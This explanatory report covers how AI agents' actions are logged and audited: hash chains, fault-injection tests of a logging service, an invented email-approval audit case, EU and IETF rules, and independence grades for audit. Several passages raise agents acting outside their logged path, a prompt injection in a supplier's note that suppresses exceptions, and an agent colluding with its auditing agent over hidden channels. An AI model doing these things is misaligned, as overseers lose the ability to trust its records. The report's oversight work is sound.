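Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

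Suppose a refund agent's log has three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Decision | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow a refund of $80 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deny a refund of $9,000 | b29f |
| 3 | Allow a refund of $450 | 40da |

If someone changes "Deny" to "Allow" in entry 2, a verifier that recalculates the fingerprint from 7c1e and the new text will not get b29f. Replacing b29f with the new fingerprint creates a mismatch at entry 3, whose fingerprint depends on b29f. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later fingerprint too. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do that, unless the formula also includes a secret key.

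Now suppose the database crashes and loses entry 3. Entries 1 and 2 still have the right fingerprints and consecutive numbers, and neither refers to entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening agents' genetic engineering work, states that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". The agent has paid out $450, but an auditor who verifies the log will find nothing wrong.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain revealed the tampering at every position except the log's last entry.

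### Checkpoints held by somebody else

A checkpoint records the number of entries in a log and its latest fingerprint. If a customer had received the checkpoint "3 entries, 40da" before the crash, the two-entry log would not match it. Neither would a log that somebody had rewritten from entry 2 onwards, even with the fingerprints recalculated.

The checkpoint has to be stored where the operator can't tamper with it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may turn dishonest without anyone else knowing when, and they aim to protect everything written before then. Several agent designs rely on the operator to store the outside copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, describes a permission service that supplies its latest fingerprint on request so that operators can store it elsewhere.

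Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, where no single company controls them. They estimate that a checkpoint after every 100 entries would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry per second, that interval leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected. In Shaw's exported logs, several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet.

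Checkpoints also can't reveal an action that never entered the log, even when an independent party holds them. Zhao's proof about sealed entries applies to checkpoints too. *HANSARD* proposes that a separate witness number every event on each channel it watches, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering.

### Recording before answering

A crash can destroy an entry milliseconds after the service has allowed an action, long before the next checkpoint. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that a service that answers before saving its record cannot guarantee that the record will survive. Oathpost therefore saves first. For each request, it takes these steps:

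1. Check that the service and its policy engine have the same version of the rules.
2. Read the agent's counters, such as its number of recent calls.
3. Look up the tool that the agent wants to use.
4. Evaluate the rules in two separate programs, which must agree.
5. Check budgets, approvals, delegated permissions and emergency stops.
6. Add the decision to the hash chain and wait for the database to confirm that it has saved the entry.
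7. Build the answer and send it.

If a step fails, the service normally returns an error instead of a decision. The client library then follows a setting called the fail mode. In "closed" mode, it refuses the tool call. In "open with alert" mode, it saves a gap marker, a note that the call ran without a decision, before letting the call run.

When the database fails, the closed mode stops every agent that uses it. A company may accept that for an agent that handles refunds but not for one that only looks up delivery times. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a recorder that puts the agent's work first. According to Shaw, it never blocks the agent, and it drops events when it can't reach the system that collects them.

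Oathpost also has enforcing roles, which block denied calls, and observing roles, which let them run so that a company can see what its rules would have stopped. Its documentation recommends closed mode for enforcing roles, but the default is "open with alert". Unless a company changes the setting, its agents keep acting without permission during an outage. Shaw's results for enforcing roles apply only to those set to closed mode.

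### Five properties of a complete record

Shaw defines a complete record by five properties, which correspond closely to what a financial auditor would test.

| Property | Meaning | What an auditor would call it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recorded | Every decision a client received is in the chain exactly once, with the same outcome | Completeness and accuracy |
| Single record | No request has two decision entries | Occurrence |
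| No phantom record | Every decision entry belongs to a request that a client sent | Occurrence |
| Chain intact | The entry numbers have no gaps and every fingerprint is correct | Protection against later changes |
| Fail mode honoured | An enforcing, closed role's call runs only after a recorded permission; an observing role's call leaves a decision entry or a gap marker | Completeness of the calls that ran |

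A verifier with only the chain can test just one of these, "chain intact". Testing the others requires a second record, for which Shaw used the clients' records. Every request carried a unique number, and the client program recorded the answer it received.

### Thirteen kinds of fault

In each run, the client program sent about 30 requests per second for 75 seconds, half from an enforcing role and half from an observing one. In most runs, Shaw caused a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it 20 seconds later. The 13 kinds of fault included stopping, killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing its network connection, and filling its storage. Shaw also killed the service and disabled its policy engine and the cache that holds its counters. Shaw did five runs with each kind of fault and five without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

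After each run, Shaw killed the service so that it could write nothing more. The checker then read the chain from the database and compared it with the client's record. All 70 chains passed verification, and the checker found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request with two decision entries and no entry without a request.

The table shows some of the conditions.

| Condition (five runs each) | Decision received | Refused with an error | No answer | No answer, but in the chain | Decision received late |
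|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Service killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Cache killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

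When the storage filled up, for instance, the service kept processing requests for a few seconds until it had used the last free space. It then refused every request until Shaw freed more space, rather than answer without a record.

The absence of losses among 125,112 decisions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an entry is at risk mainly in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault, and most of the decisions were made outside those periods. Shaw therefore counts faults instead of decisions, which gives only five trials for most kinds of fault.

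These runs did not show whether an application obeyed the answer. Shaw tested the fifth property by making 17,810 calls through the real client library in 20 more runs, and killed the database, the service or the cache in 15 of them. No call by the enforcing, closed role ran without a recorded permission. Every observing call left a decision entry or a gap marker.

### A weakened version that had to fail

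A checker that finds no losses may be unable to detect them. Shaw therefore repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit, a weaker setting that should cause losses. This setting lets PostgreSQL, the database Oathpost uses, report success before the record has reached permanent storage, according to Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a page from the PostgreSQL manual.

In five runs with the weakened setting, the checker found seven decisions that clients had received but that were missing from the chain, at least one per run. The service had sent all seven between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after Shaw issued the kill command. Every chain still verified because the missing entries were the newest. Five runs of the same crash with the normal setting lost nothing. If the setting made no difference, all five runs with losses would fall in the weakened group by chance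 only once in 252 times.

An auditor could test a reconciliation in the same way, by removing a known sale from a copy of the ledger and checking whether the reconciliation detects the omission. Without this step, a clean result can be misleading. Shaw describes another recorder, Tracekit, whose developers killed it 30 times in each mode and lost no records. They acknowledged that this test can't cover the period when delayed saving leaves records at risk.

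Losses like these can also happen without a deliberately weak setting. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) killed the main copy of an agent log while it was receiving entries and switched to a backup. The switch lost one acknowledged entry in 40, and the remaining log still passed verification.

Shaw's weakened version tests only whether the checker detects missing answers. Nobody planted duplicate or phantom entries, so we can be less confident in the zeros for those properties.

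### Decisions and executions

The faults did produce the opposite mismatch, in which the chain recorded decisions that the client did not receive in time. In 287 cases, the chain held a decision but the client got no answer. In one more, the service saved a permission but lost its database connection before receiving confirmation, so it returned an error. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those received, took more than two seconds to arrive. Oathpost's client library stops waiting after two seconds and applies the fail mode.

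An auditor therefore can't conclude from an "allow" entry that the action happened. For a closed role, the client may have given up and refused the call. Adding up the refunds marked "allow" in the log could overstate the refunds the agent paid.

A "deny" entry does not show that an action was blocked either, because calls denied to an observing role still run. The auditor has to read the separate field that records which decision took effect. Arslan notes that, when Janus relies on a client library, a client can ignore even a binding refusal and make the payment, and only the payment's own record would show it.

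An auditor could also overcount calls. With the cache down, 65 observing calls had both a decision entry and a gap marker, because the client had stopped waiting while the service was still deciding. An auditor who added permitted and unrecorded calls would count those 65 twice. Shaw suggests two remedies but did not test them. The client could send its deadline with the request, so the service would not record a decision too late to use, or the client could link each gap marker to the decision it had given up on.

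An auditor has to check the payment system to find out whether a refund happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows why software needs the same check. Xu crashed an agent's software after an action took effect but before the software recorded it as complete. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target system, all 100 such outcomes stayed ambiguous, even though no action happened twice.

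### The cost in throughput

In Shaw's tests, one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. The median rate is enough for nearly 300 agents if each makes one call every five seconds.

At low load, adding the entry took about 45% of the service's time per decision. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so the service locks a customer's chain while it adds an entry, and extra writers on the same chain barely help. Each customer has a separate chain, and the service completed about 3.1 times as many decisions with four customers as with one.

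Other prototypes that save a record before allowing an action give very different figures.

| Prototype | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw | Decisions per second for one customer, 99% within half a second | 58.5 |
| Beshane | Decisions per second, waiting for the disk each time | about 242 |
| Beshane | Decisions per second, without waiting for the disk | 27,193 |
| Arslan | Log entries per second from 256 simultaneous writers | 195,393 |
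| Arslan | Median delay added to each controlled step | 5.39 to 13.46 ms |
| Xu | Speed relative to a version without the safeguards | about one-seventh |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because they come from different machines and measure different amounts of work. Arslan's high rate is for writing entries alone, with many writers sharing each wait for the disk, while Shaw's figure covers the whole decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues report a median of only 0.048 milliseconds per event, but they say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals.

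The comparison with Beshane does show that logging can be slow for different reasons. Waiting for the disk made Beshane's prototype about 112 times slower. In Oathpost, the disk accounts for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds that each entry locks the chain, and messages to and from the database take longer. A company would have little reason to choose the weaker setting that lost seven decisions, because it raised the rate only from 58.5 to 59.6 per second, well within the variation between runs.

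Distance from the database has a larger effect. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, the service delivered about one decision per second, though 30 requests arrived per second.

Requiring a record also reduces availability. Xu's full version does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and faults in saving that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved.

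### Relying on the test at another company

Shaw ran everything on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, with a development version of one product. The speeds and the number of late answers would be different on other hardware. Steps 6 and 7 would still happen in the same order, but whether that order prevents losses depends on the underlying storage.

Shaw killed the database program but never cut the power, so the tests could not detect a disk that reports data as saved while the data are still in temporary memory. Killing a program leaves that memory intact, but a power cut can erase it. Shaw also assumed an honest operator and caused only one fault at a time.

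PCAOB standard AS 1105 defines reperformance as the independent execution of a control that company staff originally performed. A developer's test of their own product doesn't meet that definition. Shaw published the client records and a second checking program that shares no code with the first, so outsiders can recompute the counts. But they can't yet repeat the experiment from what Shaw published, because the archive doesn't include the chains and Oathpost's source code won't be public until the product's first release.

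An auditor at a company that uses Oathpost would also have to check that the company's own installation has its enforcing roles set to closed and that its database waits for writes to reach the disk. As with any automated control, the auditor would need evidence that nobody changed those settings or the program during the period. The agent must also have no other route to its tools, because a refund that bypasses the service leaves no entry in the log.

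## A claim that a person approved every email an agent sent

Shaw tested whether a log kept every decision clients had received. Customers and regulators often start from a less precise claim, such as a sentence in a company's documentation. Zhao takes the sentence "a person approves every external email" and works out what an auditor would need in order to check it. The case is invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent for it.

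A firm uses an agent to summarise the documents in one folder and email them to an outside lawyer. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net. The agent's log shows that someone using the account of an employee, Alvarez, confirmed the email in the chat window. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the delivery. But the authorization server has no record of issuing a permission for that email. Whether the firm's claim that a person approved every email is false depends on what counts as approval, which the claim doesn't define.

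### Making the claim testable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this definition because it specifies none of these details.

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Before accepting a job under that standard, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. Here is the firm's sentence, revised with those two questions in mind.

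| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent writes the agent log, the authorization server writes the grant log, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. The firm's identity team exports the grant log for the auditor, and its IT department exports the delivery log |
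| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

A grant is a permission that the authorization server issues and records. The gateway calculates the fingerprint of every attachment it delivers, so a changed file would not match its grant.

The new claim is narrower than the old sentence. An agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email would not violate P-7, because the policy covers only attachments. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person may approve them all at once. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

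The auditor and the firm agree on the decision rule before looking at the records. Otherwise the firm could wait for an email without a grant to turn up and then explain that a click in the chat window had always counted. The rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email in scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
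- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope, and every one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Five states of evidence

Zhao takes the March claim through five states, each with different evidence.

| State | Evidence | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings | No record of any email | March claim undecidable |
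| B | Email tx-19, on which all three logs agree | Grant log and delivery log | This email complied |
| C | Email tx-23, with a click but no grant | Complete grant log | March claim contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31, with part of the grant log lost | The lost hour of the grant log | This email undecidable |
| E | A fourth email, missing from the agent log | Delivery log, which doesn't identify the sender | This email undecidable |

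In State A, the auditor has only the list of tools the agent may use and the settings for an approval step. The agent can email any address, although its task involves one outside lawyer. That is worth reporting, but it doesn't show what happened in March. The settings show only what the agent could do, and an approval step can fail even when it is switched on.

In State B, the server logged at 10:02:11 on 4 March that Alvarez had approved grant g-5531. The gateway logged the delivery of tx-19 at 10:02:15, and the recipient and fingerprint match those in the grant. This email complied with P-7. To support the March claim, though, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

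The email to press@example.net (tx-23) falls under State C. The gateway recorded its delivery, and the agent's log shows the agent sent it. The server's log is complete for the whole period when somebody could have approved a grant, and it contains no grant for this email. The claim covers every email, so one violation contradicts it. A firm with one unapproved email in 500 gets the same verdict as a firm that never asked for approval, so an auditor should also report the number of violations. Zhao leaves aside materiality, which is how large an error has to be before it matters.

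In State D, the agent's log resembles the one in State C. It has no reference to a grant for tx-31 and no correlation identifier, a shared number that links entries about the same email in different logs. But a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, so a grant may have existed, and the auditor can't report a violation of P-7.

This means a firm that loses its grant log can get a milder verdict than one that keeps it. Zhao deals with this by reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. A customer could go further and make losing the log a policy violation, for instance by requiring the server to keep every grant for two years.

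In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the email is outside the claim. The server has no grant for the fourth email, so the auditor still needs to know who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

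### Why a click is not a grant

Alvarez's click on tx-23 and Alvarez's grant for tx-19 are both approvals in the ordinary sense, but different parties wrote the records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how a person gives a grant. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user signs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access requested. The server then gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token that lets it act. In another method, the user approves the request through a notification on a phone. With either method, the user deals with the server, and the server keeps the record.

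When a user approves an email by clicking in the chat window, the agent's software displays the request, receives the click and writes the log entry. A fault could make that software show the user one recipient and send the email to another, or log a click that nobody made. The agent's entry for tx-23 lists the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, but the same software wrote it, so it isn't independent evidence of what the user approved.

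Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Their draft requires the agent's software to tie each confirmation to a grant from the server. The draft leaves policies to whoever runs the agent, so the firm set its own rule in P-7, which requires each email with an attachment to have a grant naming the recipient and the attachment.

Despite the verdict on tx-23, Alvarez may have read the attachment, checked the address and clicked on purpose. The firm might then complain that it had failed on a technicality. But the firm wrote P-7, and without a grant the only evidence of Alvarez's decision is a log entry by the system under audit.

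A grant has limits too, since it can't show what the person understood. Zhao argues that making people approve every email separately instead may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes, while an auditor can still check a grant for a limited batch.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao uses a simplified model to prove when an auditor can and can't reach a verdict. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it didn't take. The gateway and the authorization server are independent writers. They accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. When the server records an approval from a signed-in account, Zhao assumes that the account's holder gave it.

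A verdict rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a valid grant | a, b | a, b |
| Agent log | a, b | a, b |
| Gateway's delivery log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Did every email have a grant? | Yes | No |

The agent log has the same two entries in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". This is Zhao's lemma, which applies whenever two possible histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one.

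The auditor can tell the histories apart by reading the gateway's log, because email c appears in it. That entry shows only that the agent sent c. To show that c violated the policy, the auditor also needs a complete grant log with no grant for c.

According to the proposition that follows the lemma, one unapproved email is enough to refute the claim. If the records show an email in scope, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then every history that fits those records contains a violation, regardless of gaps elsewhere. This is why tx-23 contradicts the March claim even though two other emails remain undecidable.

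Supporting the claim is harder. An auditor cannot return "supported" if the agent could have sent one more email without a grant and left the independent records exactly as they are. The agent could have left that email out of its own log too, so the same records would also fit a history in which the claim is false, and the lemma rules out "supported". This is the first corollary. To return "supported", the auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any email sent without a grant, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

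The second corollary applies the same reasoning to approvals. If the independent records don't show that a person approved an email with that recipient and attachment, the same records could exist even if nobody had. An auditor who had only the clicks recorded in the agent's log could therefore never return "supported".

### Signatures and the omitted email

Zhao's third corollary implies that a signed, tamper-evident log is not sufficient evidence, though companies often offer it as such. In history 2, the agent can sign its entries for a and b, link them in a hash chain and deposit a checkpoint with an outside party. The signatures, chain and checkpoint are the same as in history 1 because the agent never wrote an entry for c, and a signature check can fail only on an entry that exists.

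AIVS, an individual's draft on the IETF's site, describes a signed and hash-chained bundle from which anyone can verify that "every action in an agent session is accounted for". The corollary rules out this kind of guarantee. For example, the bundle for history 2 would pass verification even with email c missing.

Another paper, *Record Sufficiency* (2026), uses this result to distinguish whether a record is faithful from whether the recorded action followed the rules.

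The corollaries are strict because they cover anything possible, however unlikely. An auditor who had sent 10,000 test emails through an agent and found every one in its log would have some reason to trust that log, but this evidence doesn't count in the model. Financial auditors sample and accept a small risk of being wrong. Zhao sets sampling aside and doesn't present the three verdicts as an auditor's opinion. The proofs therefore show that an agent's own log can't guarantee completeness, though it may still be useful as evidence.

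### If the assumptions fail

The verdict in State C depends on the model's assumption that the audited party never invents an action. The gateway shows that tx-23 was sent from the agent's account, but people can use that account too. Only the agent's own log entry links tx-23 to the agent. An employee who had leaked the document and could write to the log might add such an entry to blame the agent. The claim would then not cover the email, because the agent didn't send it, and the verdict "contradicted" would be wrong.

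Harnesses can invent entries, as Dai and colleagues showed by modifying one to do so. An auditor who stops assuming that the harness doesn't invent entries has to treat tx-23 as undecidable, like the fourth email in State E, until an independent record identifies the sender. The proposition still holds if independent records alone show that the agent sent the email.

The second assumption is that independent writers are accurate. If the authorization server silently lost a grant, a compliant email would look like a violation. A valid hash chain would not rule this out, since Shaw's weakened service lost seven decisions and every chain still verified. Errors can also make a false claim look supported. The gateway might fail to log a delivery, or a colleague might approve a grant on a computer where Alvarez was still signed in.

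| Result | If the audited party can invent actions | If independent writers can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma: same records, same verdict | Holds | Holds |
| Proposition: one exception refutes the claim | Holds only if independent records show that the agent acted | Fails, because the grant or the delivery record may be wrong |
| Corollaries: no support without independent evidence | Hold | Hold, but independent evidence may no longer be enough |
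| Support from matching every delivery to a grant | Holds if the auditor starts from a complete gateway log | Fails, because a delivery may be missing or an approval false |

The corollaries still hold because they give conditions under which a claim can't be supported, and allowing more kinds of error can't make a claim easier to support. If the gateway might miss any email, there is always a possible history with one more violation, so no sound rule could ever return "supported". In practice the auditor would have to test the controls over the gateway and the server and accept some remaining risk, as with a company's reports.

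Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a design for this kind of cross-checking and acknowledge the same weakness. Their design doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who collude across all the roles. In the email case, both independent logs come from other departments of the same firm, so they would be little help if its managers wanted to hide an email to the press.

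Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records, and in some cases re-sign a shortened log. It would count right and wrong verdicts and time each check. Until somebody runs it, we won't know how reliably auditors would apply the rule to real logs, which are much messier than these.

### What European rules require

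Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) explains. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

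The same amendment postponed the log-keeping duties of both the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them. Those organisations must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the firm kept its March logs for only six months, it could delete the last of them at the end of September, before many disputes would have started.

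Zhao argues that following Article 12 is not enough to back up a company's claims, because the article requires recording but doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim or say who should write them. A duty to log events automatically would not by itself oblige the firm to keep a grant log or a gateway log. Article 12 also may not apply to the firm, since whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it.

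Article 14, on human oversight, now has the same dates. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, and a log of clicks is not evidence that they can do either.

Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but neither was final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. It went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026, the latest step on record.

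The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft of the European standard, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. The draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as one of the documents it builds on. VDE, a German technical association, says the standard is intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. If it is harmonised, companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

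The draft's contents list includes choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and recording events that help to analyse hazards or monitor a product after sale. It has no heading for a second, independent record, although a broader heading could cover such a requirement. Approval of a single email does not clearly fit any of the listed kinds of event, so the firm might have to decide for itself whether to log it.

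### What the IETF drafts would add

The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, has drafts on agents that are closer to the email case. Anyone can submit a draft, and it creates no legal duty. It expires after six months unless somebody renews it.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues dates from July 2026, and an IETF working group has had its own version since September. The July text requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. Two of those fields would help with the firm's undecidable emails. The correlation identifier was missing in State D, and the agent's authenticated identifier could resolve State E if the gateway recorded it.

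The fields also include the action requested and the decision on it, but not the action's details. An auditor could see that the server had allowed the agent to send an email, but not the recipient or the attachment, and so could not check P-7. Under the draft, each organisation also sets its own criteria for compliance. Zhao recommends adding the details of each action to the minimum fields and tying every approval to the exact details it covers.

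*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs, with a hash chain and optional signatures. Each entry must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This is useful because an approval logged afterwards isn't evidence that anyone approved in advance. But the software that writes the entry also supplies this label, and the draft doesn't require the outside timestamp that could back it up.

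The entry must name its writer only if the writer is not the agent. If the field is empty, a reader should assume that the agent wrote the entry. A log that relied entirely on the agent could therefore satisfy this part of the format. The draft is an individual submission from 19 August 2026, and it still gives August 2026 as the start date of the EU's logging duty.

Only the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is designed around records written by separate parties. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its decisions and actions, and each outside service records the requests it receives. Each service must record what it observed, not what the agent reported. In the email case, this would routinely give the auditor something like the gateway's log. The draft also permits a weaker arrangement in which each agent's operator runs its own store of audit records, and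 says this places more trust in the operator.

That architecture is far from being a standard. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject, which can lead to a working group, but the IETF declined on 6 July. The current draft is an individual submission from 7 September that expires on 11 March 2027.

Zhao suggests that future guidance recommend that every organisation name a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. To protect privacy, the second record should hold only the fields that the decision rule needs. The firm doesn't have to wait for that guidance to act on its own worksheet, which already recommends that the gateway record which program sends each email and check for a grant before delivering it. A working grant check would have stopped tx-23 before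 it reached press@example.net.

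## A purchasing agent, audited with three degrees of independence

Zhao treats a record as either independent of the audited party or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead grades independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. Its main example is an agent that checks a company's purchases.

### Three scales

The first scale is about who controls the auditor. Operators who review their own agent get 0, and a second team with the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the audited company hires and pays gets 2, as would the ordinary auditor of a listed company. An auditor gets 3 only if it has enforceable access and a third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays it.

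The second scale covers the technical components that the auditor and the agent share, since auditors increasingly use AI agents too. An auditing agent scores 0 if it uses the same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting as the agent it audits. It can score 2 if its model and tools come from a different vendor. A score of 3 requires models from several vendors, plus ordinary rule-based software for the most important checks. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the score can't exceed 1.

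The third scale is about who could have altered the evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Grade | Evidence | Example | Tampering that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | A monthly statement that the agent checked every invoice and found three problems | Changes by anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | An unsigned entry showing that the agent opened invoice 7731 | Changes by the operator or the provider |
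| 2 | Signed records in a log with an outside witness | The same entry, signed, in a log whose checkpoints the witness holds | Entries the provider invents before they reach the log |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | The same entry, signed with a key that only the attested program can use | Attacks on the protected hardware itself |

Attested hardware is a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. It produces a signed fingerprint of the program's code and settings. The auditor compares this with the published fingerprint and confirms that the signing key belongs to that program. The auditor then checks each record's signature, that the log contains the record, and that later versions of the log only added entries. These checks prove which program ran, but not that it made good decisions.

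The evidence score is the lowest grade among the records that the auditor's opinion is based on, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. If a regulator's auditor runs the same model as the audited agent and uses the agent's own account as evidence, the audit scores 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0.

One company has applied the scales to its own records and given itself 2 for control and 2 for evidence. The exercise's author acknowledges that these grades are a self-review, which scores 0 on the first scale.

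### What a record covers

A record can receive the top evidence grade and still leave out most of what the auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a program that saves only part of each page. The fingerprint is still correct because it matches the part that was saved.

They therefore require a separate statement of scope for every record the opinion rests on, giving the population covered, anything left out, and whether the observation finished. For the purchasing agent, a statement might read, "1,200 invoices received by email in March; paper invoices excluded; stopped after invoice 1,150." Without this statement, an auditor could verify every signature in the file and never learn that the record omits the paper invoices and the last 50 emailed ones.

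The statement can be wrong too, so an auditor would still want to compare the figure of 1,200 with a source outside the agent's records, such as a count from the company's mail server.

### Three audits of the same agent

The purchasing agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, a check accountants call three-way matching. It flags exceptions and drafts findings. Ghanem and Al-Bander work out by reasoning, without running an agent, which of four faults each of three audits could find.

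| Fault | Self-review (0, 0, 0) | Internal audit (1, 0, 1) | Outside audit (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent suppress an exception | No | Possibly, but the auditing agent tends to miss what the first one missed | Possibly, with a nearly independent chance |
| A supplier's invoice arrives twice, the second time with altered payee details | Only if the agent notices | Possibly, with the same weakness | Yes |
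| An operator rewrites the log of exceptions | No | No | Yes |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding | Does not arise | No | Yes, with a reservation |

(The scores in brackets are for control, shared components and evidence, in that order.)

In the self-review, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander think most monitoring dashboards offer no more than this.

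The internal audit's overall grade is still 0, though the audit looks much more serious. A separate team runs a second agent, which repeats the matching from the provider's logs. The second agent uses a model from the same family and has the same connections to the company's systems, so text that misled the first agent would probably mislead it too. An operator with access to the host computer can also rewrite the logs before the team reads them.

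For the outside audit, a separate firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a rule-based program, and the purchasing agent runs on attested hardware. The program always catches the duplicate invoice if somebody wrote a rule for duplicates with altered details. A rewritten log fails the consistency check. Secret cooperation should be impossible because the agents share neither a vendor nor tools, but Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that hidden channels might remain. Their later calculations treat secret cooperation as a matter of chance.

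The outside audit gets an overall grade of 2. It would get a 3 if a regulator or another third party appointed the auditor, which would require no new technology. At every grade, a named person has to issue the opinion, although AI systems may gather evidence for it.

### Counting similar reviewers

A company might try to improve the internal audit by adding more auditing agents. Whether this helps depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Let n be the number of reviewers and r the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. The average of their verdicts is then as precise as the average of this many independent reviewers:

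effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Here is the result for r = 0.5.

| Reviewers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.98 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2 here. Even if the company ran a thousand similar agents, they would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

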